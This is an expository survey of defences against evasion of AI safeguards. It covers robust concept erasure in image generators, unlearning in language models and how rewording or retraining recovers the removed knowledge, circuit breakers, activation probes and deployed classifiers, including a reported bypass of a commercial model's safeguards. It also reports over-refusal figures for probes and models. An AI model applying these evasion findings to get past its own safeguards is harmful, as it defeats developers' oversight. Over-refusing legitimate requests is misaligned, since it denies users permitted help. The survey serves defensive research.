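When a search program finds an input that restores an erased concept, developers can train the model to ignore that input, then search for another and repeat. Researchers call this adversarial training. They had already used it to protect image classifiers, and in 2024 two groups applied it to concept erasure.

### Training against a search

Adversarial training has the form of a contest:

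$$\min_\theta\ \max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le r}\ L(\theta,\ s+\delta).$$

Here $s$ is the embedding of the erased name, $\delta$ is a change to it, $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, and $L$ measures how readily the model still draws the concept. The inner part looks for the change, no larger than $r$, that best brings back the Eiffel Tower. The outer part adjusts the weights so that this change no longer works.

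In *R.A.C.E*, Kim, Min and Yang (2024) added adversarial training to Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD). A full search for embeddings that restore the erased concept would take far too long to run before every training update. They found that an embedding tuned at a single step of image generation could restore nudity in a model edited with ESD, so their method, RACE, searches at only one step. It then trains the noise predictor to respond to the altered embedding the way ESD trains it to respond to the concept's name.

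RACE reduced the success rate of UnlearnDiffAtk, the program that adds a few tokens to a prompt, from 36% to 4% for Van Gogh's style, from 68% to 38% for a church and from 80% to 47% for nudity. The drop was smaller for violence, from 79% to 68%, and for illegal acts, from 85% to 80%. RACE protects a small neighbourhood around one embedding, which probably covers little of a concept that can appear in so many different ways.

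The protection also made other pictures worse. With nudity erased, the FID rose from 18.9 to 25.2 (lower is better). With parachutes erased, a classifier recognised other objects in 41% of pictures, compared with 57% for plain ESD.

A small change to the embedding of "Eiffel Tower" is also a poor model of an indirect request, because a description has different words in different positions and its embeddings may lie well outside the neighbourhood. Kim and colleagues also erased three close synonyms of "nudity" to widen the coverage. Success on ordinary user prompts fell from 5% to 2%, but UnlearnDiffAtk still succeeded 46% of the time and the FID rose to 31.0.

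### Moving the defence into the text encoder

The second method, AdvUnlearn, comes from the group behind UnlearnDiffAtk. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024) describe it in *Defensive Unlearning with Adversarial Training for Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*. In their method, the search and the training no longer have exactly opposite objectives. The search looks for an extra token that makes the edited model's noise estimate match the original model's estimate for the erased concept. The training then applies ESD's objective to the prompt with that token, and penalizes changes in the response to harmless prompts drawn from a list of 243.

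Their experiments on nudity show why they needed the penalty, and why it was not enough:

| Version | Part of the model trained | UnlearnDiffAtk succeeds | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | Noise predictor | 73.2% | 18.2 |
| With adversarial training | Noise predictor | 43.5% | 26.5 |
| With adversarial training and the penalty | Noise predictor | 64.8% | 19.9 |
| With adversarial training and the penalty | Text encoder | 21.1% | 19.3 |

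When the noise predictor was trained, the penalty restored image quality but removed most of the protection. Training the text encoder instead improved both image quality and protection, although the images matched their prompts slightly less well than the original model's. For Van Gogh's style, 2% of attacks succeeded against the final method, compared with 36% against ESD. For churches, the rates were 6% and 60%.

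Each training update took 79 seconds on one graphics card, mostly because of the 30-step search, so the full 1,000 updates would take about 22 hours. A one-step search reduces this to a little over three hours, but UnlearnDiffAtk then succeeds 28.9% of the time.

Developers can plug the finished text encoder into other models. It cut the attack success rate from 95.7% to 16.2% in Stable Diffusion 1.5, but only from 90.1% to 61.3% in DreamShaper, a less similar model. Anyone with an open model's files can also swap the old text encoder back in, which removes the protection because the part that forms the picture is unchanged.

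In Zhang and colleagues' own tests, learned embeddings still restored nudity in 39% of cases and the six tested concepts in 24 to 48%.

### Making forbidden prompts resemble safe ones

*TEA* (Farashah, Shi and colleagues, 2026) also retrains only the text encoder, but does not search for adversarial inputs during training. It starts with 50 prompts that ask for nudity and pairs each with five safe prompts for a similar scene. It trains a small classifier to tell the two groups apart from their embeddings, while training the encoder to make the classifier label the forbidden prompts as safe. A penalty keeps the embeddings of the safe prompts close to their original values. If the encoder makes the two groups indistinguishable, the rest of the model has no information with which to treat them differently.

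They support this with a simple bound. Let $R_c$ be the average probability that a forbidden prompt produces the concept, and $R_s$ the same probability for a safe prompt. Then

$$R_c \le R_s + g,$$

where $g$ is the largest difference that any classifier in a broad class can find between the shares of the two groups it flags. If safe prompts produce nudity 1% of the time and the best classifier finds a difference of 4 percentage points, forbidden prompts can produce it at most 5% of the time. But this is an average over a chosen collection of prompts. A new code that is rare or absent in the collection could work every time without affecting the average.

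Farashah and colleagues tested TEA on three published sets of adversarial prompts, MMA, Ring-A-Bell and P4D. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, TEA cut the prompts' average success rate from 92.6% to 1.1%. With AdvUnlearn the rate was 1.4%, so TEA's main improvement is in training time, which is about five seconds. It also matches pictures to harmless prompts slightly better. On the user prompts of I2P, TEA left eight detections of exposed body parts, over 99% fewer than the original model.

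One of their experiments partly explains this result. When they trained the encoder to disguise only the words that carried the concept, 28.3% of the MMA prompts still worked, compared with 1.2% when they included every word. The traces of the concept that MACE's developers had found in neighbouring words seem to have been enough here to bring it back.

Few robust erasure methods have been extended beyond Stable Diffusion 1.4, and TEA was less effective on newer models. On Stable Diffusion 3.5, it reduced the average attack success rate from 42.8% to 7.5%. Two of the retrained encoders also fit Flux, where they reduced the rate from 66.2% to 24.5% without further training. The 24.5% figure is too high because the nudity detector flagged clothed people. According to a second automatic judge, the success rate on Flux was below 1% for two of the prompt sets and fell from 46.8% to 16.5% for Ring-A-Bell.

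### Finding every direction that leads back

Both 2024 methods start from the erased name, whereas PARSE searches the text encoder's whole vocabulary for words that affect the picture similarly. In *To Erase, or Not to Erase*, Saha, Anguluri and Gaur (2026) measure a word's effect as the difference between the model's noise estimates with and without it. They rank the words by how closely each one's effect resembles the concept's, then use sample pictures to discard false matches. When the target is "apple", for example, this check keeps "fruit" off the list of matches. The rest of the vocabulary, about 40,000 entries, becomes the list of words to preserve.

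Each word to erase corresponds to a direction among the values in the cross-attention layers. PARSE removes from these directions whatever they share with the preserved words. It arranges the remainder as perpendicular columns of length 1 in a grid $E$ and replaces every value $v$ with

$$v' = v - E E^{T} v,$$

which deletes the part of $v$ that lies along those directions. Taken literally, the first step would leave nothing to erase. A token's embedding has 768 numbers, so its values can point in at most 768 independent directions, and 40,000 preserved words would almost certainly use them all. The program presumably keeps only the main directions of the preserved words.

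PARSE then searches for a learned embedding that still restores the concept. If enough of that embedding's direction is new, PARSE adds it to $E$ and searches again, up to five times. A one-time calculation takes nearly five hours on several high-end processors, and erasing a concept then takes about 11 minutes.

Saha and colleagues also ran earlier methods through the same tests, including one with paraphrased prompts. The table shows how often nudity returned.

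| Method | Paraphrases | Adversarial text | Learned embedding | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 80.1% | 82.2% | 84.9% | 14.2 |
| UCE | 60.5% | 70.9% | 71.2% | 14.6 |
| ESD | 39.7% | 44.2% | 86.1% | 15.0 |
| RACE | 22.9% | 32.2% | 84.0% | 20.4 |
| AdvUnlearn | 10.7% | 5.4% | 67.7% | 15.8 |
| PARSE | 6.4% | 5.4% | 3.4% | 14.2 |

The first column is the most relevant to rewording. RACE and AdvUnlearn trained against small artificial changes, yet they also became much more resistant to ordinary paraphrases. They gained far less protection against learned embeddings. Only PARSE, which trains against such embeddings, blocked nearly all of these attacks, as STEREO had done earlier with a greater loss of image quality.

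The exact percentages are less reliable than the ranking. Zhang and colleagues measured AdvUnlearn's failure rate for nudity at 21% with adversarial text and 39% with a learned embedding, whereas this comparison gives 5% and 68%. At least some of the labels in PARSE's results for objects and styles must also be wrong, because one table gives almost the same figures for Van Gogh's style as another gives for Monet's, and the same happens with a garbage truck and a parachute.

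Saha and colleagues acknowledge that PARSE works with single vocabulary items in fixed sentence patterns, which limits it for concepts that depend on several words or on context. This is a serious limit for indirect requests, because harmless words can combine to produce an erased concept. "France", "iron" and "lattice" each have harmless uses and belong on the list of words to preserve, but together they can produce the Eiffel Tower. The vocabulary search cannot catch these combinations, though the search for learned embeddings may catch some of them.

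### Recognising poodles as mammals

On the SEE benchmark, erasing "vehicle" had left almost every car in place, even with AdvUnlearn. One explanation was that the developers' instruction was incomplete. *Compositional Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Hierarchically Grounded Semantic Surgery* (Dai, Zou and colleagues, 2026) completes the instruction automatically with WordNet, a database that arranges words in a hierarchy. When the target is "mammal" and the prompt mentions a poodle, the program finds "poodle" below "mammal" and marks it for erasure. It checks whole compounds first, so that it does not mistake the "bat" in "baseball bat" for the animal.

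The method, HGSS, changes no weights. It subtracts the concept's direction from the prompt's embedding, as an earlier method called Semantic Surgery does. It also adjusts the embedding three times during the first part of image generation to keep each adjective attached to the right noun. Otherwise, removing a blue car next to a dog may produce a blue dog.

In SEE's subclass test, the unedited model drew the broader concept in 91.7% of pictures, compared with 29.5% for Semantic Surgery and 10.0% for HGSS. For vehicles, the rate fell from 95.7% to 6.3%. Almost all of the improvement over Semantic Surgery came from recognising the words, since adjusting adjectives alone left the rate at 29.4%. This strongly supports the view that much of the apparent evasion on SEE resulted from an incomplete instruction.

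However, HGSS scored only 30.0% on the concepts it was meant to preserve. Earlier methods scored 53 to 67%, but Dai and colleagues built their test set differently, so the scores are not directly comparable. Semantic Surgery scored about the same as HGSS, so extra damage to preserved concepts cannot explain the improvement between the two. Such damage may explain part of both methods' lead over those that edit weights.

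A hierarchy of words helps less when a request describes a concept instead of naming it. Nothing in "an iron lattice tower in France" is a subclass of the Eiffel Tower, so HGSS would have to rely on comparing embeddings. HGSS also runs outside the model's weights, so anyone who operates the model can switch it off.

### Changing how the picture forms

The methods described so far work on the link between text and picture. VisualErase, by Xiang and colleagues, instead trains the noise predictor on pairs of pictures. In each pair, one picture shows the concept and the other is an edited copy without it. For Van Gogh's style, they paired 100 paintings with realistic versions of the same scenes, making 1,000 pairs in total. For nudity, they added clothes to 109 pictures.

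Let $x$ be the compressed version of the first picture, $y$ that of the edited copy and $n$ the random noise. At step $t$ the model sees $z_t = a_t x + b_t n$, where $a_t$ and $b_t$ set the mixture. Ordinary training would teach it to estimate $n$. VisualErase teaches it to estimate

$$n' = \frac{z_t - a_t y}{b_t},$$

which is the noise it would have to remove to arrive at the edited copy.

Suppose a single number represents the tower, with $x = 1$, $y = 0$, $a_t = 0.8$, $b_t = 0.6$ and $n = 0.5$. The model's input is $0.8 + 0.3 = 1.1$. The true noise is 0.5, but the training target is $1.1 / 0.6 \approx 1.83$. In effect, the model learns to count the tower as part of the noise and remove it. Xiang and colleagues train this response with both the original prompt and an empty one. They also add a penalty that preserves the model's response to the edited copies.

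They tested the result with six attacks that use text or embeddings and with TINA+, which uses no text. TINA+ converts a picture of the concept into starting noise and tries to regenerate the picture from that noise. The table shows how often it succeeded.

| Method | Van Gogh's style | Nudity |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 76.0% | 42.4% |
| ESD | 60.0% | 39.0% |
| AdvUnlearn | 68.0% | 44.9% |
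| VisualErase | 0.0% | 0.0% |

AdvUnlearn hardly differs from the original model here, as expected, because it doesn't change the part that forms the picture. TEA doesn't change that part either, so it would probably do no better. When Xiang and colleagues trained VisualErase only with the original prompts, TINA+ still recovered Van Gogh's style 66% of the time. When they trained it only with the empty prompt, TINA+ recovered the style 2% of the time, so the protection came almost entirely from training without text.

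VisualErase also resisted the text-based attacks. UnlearnDiffAtk's success rate fell from 96% to 0% for Van Gogh's style and from 100% to 8% for pictures of Taylor Swift. The researchers attribute the remaining 8% to mistakes by the face detector. General image quality changed little, with the FID rising from 14.0 to 14.7 for Van Gogh. In some of the nudity tests, the model produced a blur instead of clothing.

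The zeros warrant caution because the Van Gogh tests used 50 cases each, and a true failure rate of nearly 6% would still produce no failures in 50 about one time in 20. Another reason for caution is that largely the same researchers developed both the erasure method and TINA+, whose starting noise already contains much of the target picture. The erasure method also requires a clear idea of what a picture looks like without the concept. This is easy to specify for nudity or a famous face but harder for violence, where the edited copy of a riot might be a parade or an empty street.

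### Inputs that nobody has tried

The table lists the kinds of input used to test each method, in its main results and in later researchers' comparisons. "Own" means the method's developers ran the test, and "others" means only another team did.

| Input | RACE | AdvUnlearn | TEA | PARSE | HGSS | VisualErase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synonyms, subclasses or close variants | Others | Others | – | Own | Own | – |
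| Paraphrases or descriptions | Others | Others | – | Own | – | – |
| New codes | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| Adversarial text | Own | Own | Own | Own | – | Own |
| Learned embeddings | Others | Own | – | Own | – | Own |
| Partly formed pictures | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| Noise made from a picture | – | Others | – | – | – | Own |

Most of the gaps in testing involve the kinds of requests ordinary users would try first. Five of the six methods have been tested on adversarial text, which usually takes a program to find, but none has been tested on newly invented codes. Such a test would take little effort and could matter, because a small misspelling was enough to undo the attention-blocking that Fan and colleagues tried on a newer model. I2P partly fills the gap in the second row, because many of its prompts only imply nudity. PARSE's paraphrase scores combine prompts that keep the concept's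 name with prompts that drop it, so they give only a rough idea of how PARSE would handle indirect requests.

The developers who attacked their own defences all used existing attacks. This matters less for UnlearnDiffAtk or a learned embedding, because these attacks run a new search using the edited model's weights. It matters more for TEA's main results, which use fixed lists of prompts that other researchers made for other models. Farashah and colleagues also ran new searches. With ten celebrities erased, UnlearnDiffAtk recovered a face in 4% of 50 pictures for TEA, compared with 76% for UCE.

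Repeating an old search does not exploit the specific features of a new defence. Someone attacking TEA could target the image-generating part of the model, which TEA leaves unchanged, and someone attacking HGSS could look for descriptions that contain no word from the relevant branch of WordNet. PARSE's developers trained it with textual inversion and then tested it with embeddings learned by the same technique, so it may have merely adapted to that test. They got broadly similar results when they trained it with other attacks, which makes this less likely.

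Farashah and colleagues also leave for future work attacks that change the model's weights, such as retraining it on a few pictures of the erased concept.

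## Suppression and monitoring inside language models

An image generator can draw from a prompt without interpreting it very deeply, so coded wording often fails to produce the intended image, as happened with misspelled character names on Playground. A language model has to work out what a request means before it can answer usefully, so if a coded request gets a relevant answer, its meaning must have been represented somewhere in the model's internal numbers. A safeguard that acts on those numbers might catch a rewording that a text filter misses.

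Each layer of a language model produces a list of numbers called activations, usually several thousand long, for every token it processes. Developers have tried scrambling the activations for a dangerous topic, diverting those that lead to a harmful answer, and monitoring activations for signs of a harmful request.

### Scrambling a topic

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for unlearning, which aims to remove a model's hazardous knowledge of biology and hacking while keeping everything else. The method, RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning), starts from documents, whereas the erasure methods for image generators mostly start from a name. The documents to forget are biology papers and texts about hacking from the code-sharing site GitHub, and Wikipedia text represents what the model should keep.

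RMU then adjusts the weights to minimise, on average over the tokens in both collections,

$$\lVert M(t_f) - c\,u \rVert^2 + \alpha\,\lVert M(t_r) - M_0(t_r) \rVert^2.$$

$M(t_f)$ is the list of activations that one layer produces for a token in the hazardous documents, $u$ is a random vector of length 1, fixed throughout training, and $c$ is a large number. The first term therefore pulls the activations for every hazardous token towards the same meaningless point. In the second term, $t_r$ is a token from Wikipedia and $M_0$ is the original model, so this term penalises any change in how the model processes ordinary text. The weight $\alpha$ balances the two terms.

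Suppose the layer has only two activations, with $u = (0.6, 0.8)$ and $c = 10$. The activations for every hazardous token, including one that used to produce (1, 2), now move towards (6, 8). The later layers receive unusually large numbers that no longer distinguish one hazardous token from another.

Li and colleagues measured the result with their own multiple-choice questions on hazardous topics and with MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. Random guessing would score about 25% on both.

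| Model | Biology, before and after | Cybersecurity, before and after | MMLU, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B | 63.7%, 31.2% | 44.0%, 28.2% | 58.1%, 57.1% |
| Yi 34B | 75.3%, 30.7% | 49.7%, 29.0% | 72.6%, 70.6% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 74.8%, 34.0% | 52.0%, 30.8% | 68.2%, 67.1% |

MMLU scores fell only slightly overall, but the models lost more of their knowledge of introductory virology and computer security, which are close to the target. Training on Wikipedia articles does little to teach a model to distinguish harmless virology from hazardous virology. Li and colleagues had collected harmless biology and computing texts for this purpose, but RMU worked better when the harmless texts were very different from the hazardous ones. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) criticises RMU and similar methods for disturbing activations without selecting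 the features that carry the hazardous knowledge.

### Whether the knowledge is gone

At first the knowledge seemed hard to recover. Li and colleagues trained simple classifiers to pick the right answers from the unlearned models' activations, and the classifiers did only slightly better than guessing. An automated search for adversarial inputs also failed, but they tried it on only one question from each field.

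Doshi and Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, then used simpler techniques to test RMU and an older unlearning method, LLMU. Rewording a question in simple ways, or putting five solved examples before it, could raise accuracy more than tenfold. Accuracy can rise that much only if it starts below 10%, which is worse than guessing on a four-choice test. Some of the gain may therefore have come from models that had stopped giving usable answers and began giving them again. Even so, a safeguard that depends on how someone phrases a question has the same weakness as a filter on text.

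Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, tested whether unlearning removes facts from a model or only hides them. They retrained unlearned models on some of the facts they were meant to forget, then asked about others that could not be inferred from the first set. If the facts were gone, retraining a model on the Eiffel Tower's height should not restore the name of its engineer. The retrained models recovered 88% of their original accuracy on the other facts, so most of the information had stayed in the weights.

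This kind of recovery requires access to the weights or a service that lets customers retrain the model. Doshi and Stickland's result matters more for an ordinary chatbot, because any user can reword a question. *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) compared six unlearning methods, including RMU, and found that they tended either to leave the knowledge recoverable or to make the model worse at handling prompts in general. Erasure methods for image generators showed a similar trade-off.

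### Leaving the material out

Developers can avoid leaving hidden knowledge in a model by removing dangerous documents before they train it. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) presents this filtering as a way to give models with downloadable weights tamper-resistant safeguards. A reworded question cannot bring back a fact the model never learned. But filtering has to happen before the most expensive stage of training, and it can miss unwanted material, as the makers of Stable Diffusion 2.0 found with explicit images. Li and colleagues add that a user who can retrain a filtered model may teach it the missing material.

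Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024) argue in *UnUnlearning* that a user can restore removed knowledge without retraining the model, by supplying it in the conversation. In their example, a developer wants a model that cannot reason about tigers. The model has learned that a cat has certain ears, eyes and a tail, that a tiger is a big striped cat, and that a zebra is big, striped and gallops. Even if the developer removes "tiger" perfectly, "cat", "big" and "striped" must stay because the model's knowledge of other animals depends on them. A user can then explain that a tiger is a big striped cat, and the model can reason about tigers again.

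The argument also applies to a model that never saw the word "tiger", so better unlearning cannot solve the problem. Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers still need to filter requests and answers. They did not run an experiment, and their point matters less when the user must supply a long technical procedure instead of a short definition, because a user who can type out the procedure already has it. However, they also count documents that a model can retrieve as knowledge, so a chatbot with web access might find the missing procedure itself.

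The argument also explains why private codes are more useful with a chatbot than with an image generator. A member of the travel club that calls the Eiffel Tower "the antenna" can tell a chatbot what the word means. That explanation is then part of the conversation, so a monitor can read it too.

### Diverting harmful answers

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, tried to interrupt the model as it began to produce a harmful answer, without removing its underlying knowledge. They trained on examples of harmful answers, often with the user's request removed. They reasoned that people can ask for the same harmful answer in countless ways, so developers should train against the answers rather than the requests.

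Let $h_0$ be the original model's activations on a harmful answer and $h$ those of the model in training. Let $g_0$ and $g$ be the same for harmless text. Training minimises

$$a\,\max\bigl(0, \cos(h_0, h)\bigr) + b\,\lVert g_0 - g \rVert.$$

The cosine is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. The first term is therefore lowest when the new activations are perpendicular to the old ones, such as when (3, 4) becomes (4, −3). The second term keeps the activations for harmless text as they were. Training begins with all the weight on the first term and gradually shifts to equal weight on both.

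Zou and colleagues tested two small models on harmful requests in plain English, in translation and with eight kinds of attack. They also measured how often the models refused ordinary requests.

| Measure | Llama 3 8B, before and after | Mistral 7B, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Complied with plain harmful requests | 12.4%, 1.2% | 57.8%, 4.9% |
| Complied with translated harmful requests | 19.3%, 3.5% | 34.1%, 7.3% |
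| Complied, average of all ten tests | 38.1%, 3.8% | 76.7%, 9.8% |
| Refused ordinary requests | 2.2%, 6.2% | 2.0%, 3.4% |

The translation results suggest that the method acts at least partly on meaning. However, a Mistral model with conventional adversarial training did better on translated requests, complying with 4.7% of them. Scores on standard tests of ability hardly changed, but Llama refused nearly three times as many ordinary requests as before.

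Coverage also depended on the training examples. When Zou and colleagues trained on one category of harm at a time, protection was strongest within that category, and training on narrow categories such as cybercrime protected less well against other harms than training on broad ones. Developers who use this method don't have to list every wording, but they still have to anticipate the kinds of answer they want to prevent. Schwinn (2024) found in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* that the original tests had overestimated robustness to attacks on embeddings, which customers normally cannot carry out.

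### Reading what a request means

The third approach leaves the model unchanged and adds a probe, a small classifier that takes the model's activations as its input. The simplest kind computes

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b),$$

where $h$ holds the activations, $w$ and $b$ are numbers learned from labelled examples, and $\sigma$ converts the result to a probability between 0 and 1. The system flags the request or answer when $p$ exceeds a threshold. When Zou and colleagues used such a probe to stop harmful answers, Llama's average compliance across five tests fell from 32.6% to 9.0%. Their own method reduced it to 3.1%, with about the same number of wrongful refusals.

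If activations represent meaning, a probe trained on English should also work on other languages. In *OMNIGUARD*, Verma, Hines and colleagues (2025) looked for the layer of Llama 3.3 70B at which a sentence and its translation had the most similar activations, compared with random pairs of sentences. They trained a small classifier on that layer using about half of their 73 languages. The classifier identified whether prompts were harmful with 86.2% accuracy in 53 natural languages and 73.1% in 20 ciphers. A sentence's activations were much less similar to those of its enciphered version than to those of its translations. This probably explains the lower accuracy on ciphers, since a probe can only detect meaning that the model's activations represent.

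Some of the test sets, such as AdvBench, contain only harmful prompts, so a high score on them doesn't show that the classifier leaves harmless prompts alone. Balani and Panda (2026) show how much this can matter in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*. They trained probes on English prompts and tested them on machine translations into nine languages. The harmless prompts were ordinary instructions in the easy version of the test, and requests that only sound dangerous in the hard version, such as a question about how to kill a frozen computer program. The score is the probability that a probe rates a random harmful prompt higher than a random harmless one, so 0.5 is chance.

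| Language | Easy harmless prompts | Harmless prompts that sound dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| English | 1.000 | 0.997 |
| French | 1.000 | 0.993 |
| Vietnamese | 1.000 | 0.981 |
| Hindi | 1.000 | 0.931 |
| Telugu | 0.998 | 0.791 |
| Swahili | 0.991 | 0.786 |
| Amharic | 0.977 | 0.561 |

These figures are for Qwen2.5 7B, and results for a second model were similar. Poor translation does not fully explain the drop, because the Telugu and Vietnamese translations scored similarly on an automatic quality measure. The probes were apparently trained on the English originals of the same prompts they were tested on in translation. This overlap should have made the test easier, so the good French scores are less impressive than they look and the near-random Amharic score is a more serious failure.

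Other studies found that probes depend heavily on wording even in English. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, traced much of the probes' success to trigger words and the typical phrasing of instructions, and found that simple classifiers based on counts of word sequences performed comparably. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) found that probes clearly beat word-based classifiers on prompts designed to defeat keyword matching. But on an independent set, much of that advantage disappeared, and the probes flagged 29 to 42% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful.

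*The Entanglement Wall* (Schwarz, 2026) made the test harder still with 70 pairs of requests matched by topic. In each pair, one request was for harmful help and the other was for legitimate work, such as analysing a malicious program after an attack. Probes on five models caught 94 to 100% of the harmful requests but also blocked 69 to 99% of the legitimate ones. Other kinds of classifier, trained on the same data, blocked fewer legitimate requests but caught only 20 to 67% of the harmful ones.

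These probes had learned from harmful and harmless requests about different topics, so they mostly recognised dangerous topics. When Schwarz trained probes on matched pairs instead, they distinguished harmful from harmless requests in all three models tested. The activations evidently contained information that the first probes had not learned to use. The failure resembles the erasure of "vehicle" that left cars in place, because in both cases the developers' examples did not specify the concept they had in mind.

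*GAVEL* (2026) reports a clearer success with a monitor that applies rules to combinations of simple elements in the model's activations, such as building trust while discussing healthcare. In one test with hidden harmful intent, the monitor detected 73% of cases, while GPT-4, which saw only the text, detected 24%.

### Altered letters

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, came closest to testing the kind of coded wording people use online. They took 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on matching themes, replaced letters with similar-looking characters, and put each request in a template that labeled the text as encoded. They tested whether the models themselves refused and did not use a probe.

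| Model | Plain harmful requests refused | Plain harmless requests refused | Altered harmful requests refused | Altered harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92% | 10% | 99% | 99% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 92% | 11% | 91% | 30% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 95% | 16% | 93% | 48% |
| Mistral 7B | 38% | 1% | 91% | 63% |

In the altered condition, Llama refused almost all requests, harmless ones as often as harmful ones, so a test that used only harmful requests would have ranked it as the safest model. When asked to decode the altered text, the models succeeded 88 to 98% of the time. Even when a model can work out what a request means, then, its decision to refuse may not depend on that meaning.

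For two of the four models, the template did more than the altered letters to weaken their ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Those models had already lost much of that ability when Zhang and colleagues put plain text in the same template. A user who respells a word without announcing a code might get a different result. The choice of characters also mattered. With a mathematical bold alphabet, Llama refused 59% of harmful requests and 41% of harmless ones.

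Translations, ciphers and similar-looking characters follow a fixed rule or appear widely in training data, but a new slang word does neither. Llama 3.3 could define fewer than half of De Kock and colleagues' incel terms without context, but it could define most of them when given instructions and example posts. A probe on the same model would presumably do worse on the terms the model could not define, and better once the conversation had made their meaning clear.

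### Classifiers in use

Companies already combine probes with separate classifiers. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, trains constitutional classifiers on artificial examples generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden content. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the first version raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 real conversations and increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%.

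That version checked requests and answers separately, but an answer written in an agreed code can look harmless when checked alone. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) therefore had one classifier check the answer together with the request. They report that this makes coded language, metaphors and substitute words easier to identify. They then reduced the computation needed by using a probe to monitor every conversation and pass only suspicious ones to the larger classifier. They estimate that a probe on a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for even a small separate classifier.

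A single word can produce a misleading spike in the activations, so training averages the probe's score over 16 consecutive tokens. It also gives the most weight to the places where the score most strongly indicates harm, because a harmful conversation usually begins with harmless text.

The table compares the successive systems. Hired testers tried to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. An attack counts as a serious vulnerability if it worked on more than five of the questions.

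| System | Cost, compared with the first row | Traffic refused | Serious vulnerabilities found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks on request and answer | 100% | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 attempts |
| One classifier for both together | 150% | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5% | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 |

The reduction in cost is large and convincing, but the evidence that the last system is also the most robust is much weaker. Testers found only one serious vulnerability in 198,000 attempts. If the last system had the same vulnerability rate as the one above it, they would have expected to find about 1.7, so the difference could easily be luck.

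Cunningham and colleagues compare the new system's 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% in the original paper, but their own version of the older design refused only 0.073%. The 0.05% is the share of all queries that the system flagged in a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, including any that were harmful. The rate could be this low even if the system often blocked chemists with legitimate questions, because few people ask Claude about chemistry that resembles weapons work. In an earlier comparison, the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did.

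Google has also deployed probes in its Gemini models. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) found that existing probe designs performed poorly when inputs shifted from short to long, and they developed new designs to handle the shift. Like Anthropic, they got the best accuracy with little compute by pairing probes with a language model used as a classifier.

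### Sending requests to a weaker model

In June 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model. Fable 5, the version for general use, had classifiers covering cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities. When a classifier flagged a request, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answered it and the user received a notice. False positives did less harm this way, because a biologist with a harmless question still got an answer. Anthropic could therefore set the classifiers to flag far more requests, and they redirected most of those about biology and chemistry.

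According to Anthropic, fewer than 5% of sessions involved any redirection. This figure is not comparable with the 0.05% for the earlier system, because a session can contain many requests and the new classifiers covered much broader subjects. The 5% is also not a false-positive rate, although Anthropic acknowledged that the classifiers sometimes caught harmless requests.

Testers in an outside bug bounty found no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours of testing. A universal jailbreak is a method that works across a whole class of harmful requests. Anthropic disclosed that the UK government's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a brief initial test.

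Three days after the launch, the US government imposed export controls on both models after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic suspended access for everyone. Anthropic explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the method had exposed only routine defensive work that weaker models could also do. It attributed this to a deliberate "safety margin" in its classifiers, which block many requests that are probably harmless, so a request that just gets past them is still unlikely to be dangerous.

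Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the reported method in over 99% of cases. That rate applies to one known method and does not measure how the classifier handles different wording. The classifier also flagged more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging, though Anthropic did not say how many more. Researchers at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, considered both extremely strong. The company adjusted its safety interventions again when it released Fable 5.1 in September, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026).

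## Proofs about what filters and erasure can guarantee

Testing covers only the requests that testers think of, while a proof can also cover requests that nobody has written yet, provided its assumptions hold. Computer scientists have proved limits on both text filters and erasure methods, which change a model's internal numbers.

### Judging text by its effect

In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) argue that no filter can decide in general whether a text carries a forbidden meaning. They start with programs, because a chatbot can write them and a company may want to block harmful ones. By Rice's theorem (1953), no procedure can correctly decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do.

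No checking program can always determine whether another program will ever draw the Eiffel Tower. If one could, it could also be used to determine whether a program finishes. Someone could take any program that draws nothing and add a final instruction to draw the tower, so that the new program draws it if and only if the original finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine in every case whether another program finishes.

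Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) show in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* that when a model can produce every finite text, a perfect filter exists if and only if some procedure can decide which texts are forbidden. If no such procedure exists, every filter misjudges infinitely many texts, and a filter that blocks everything forbidden also blocks infinitely many permitted texts. A filter can therefore perfectly enforce a list of banned phrases, but not a ban on false statements of arithmetic, because no procedure can decide which arithmetic statements are false.

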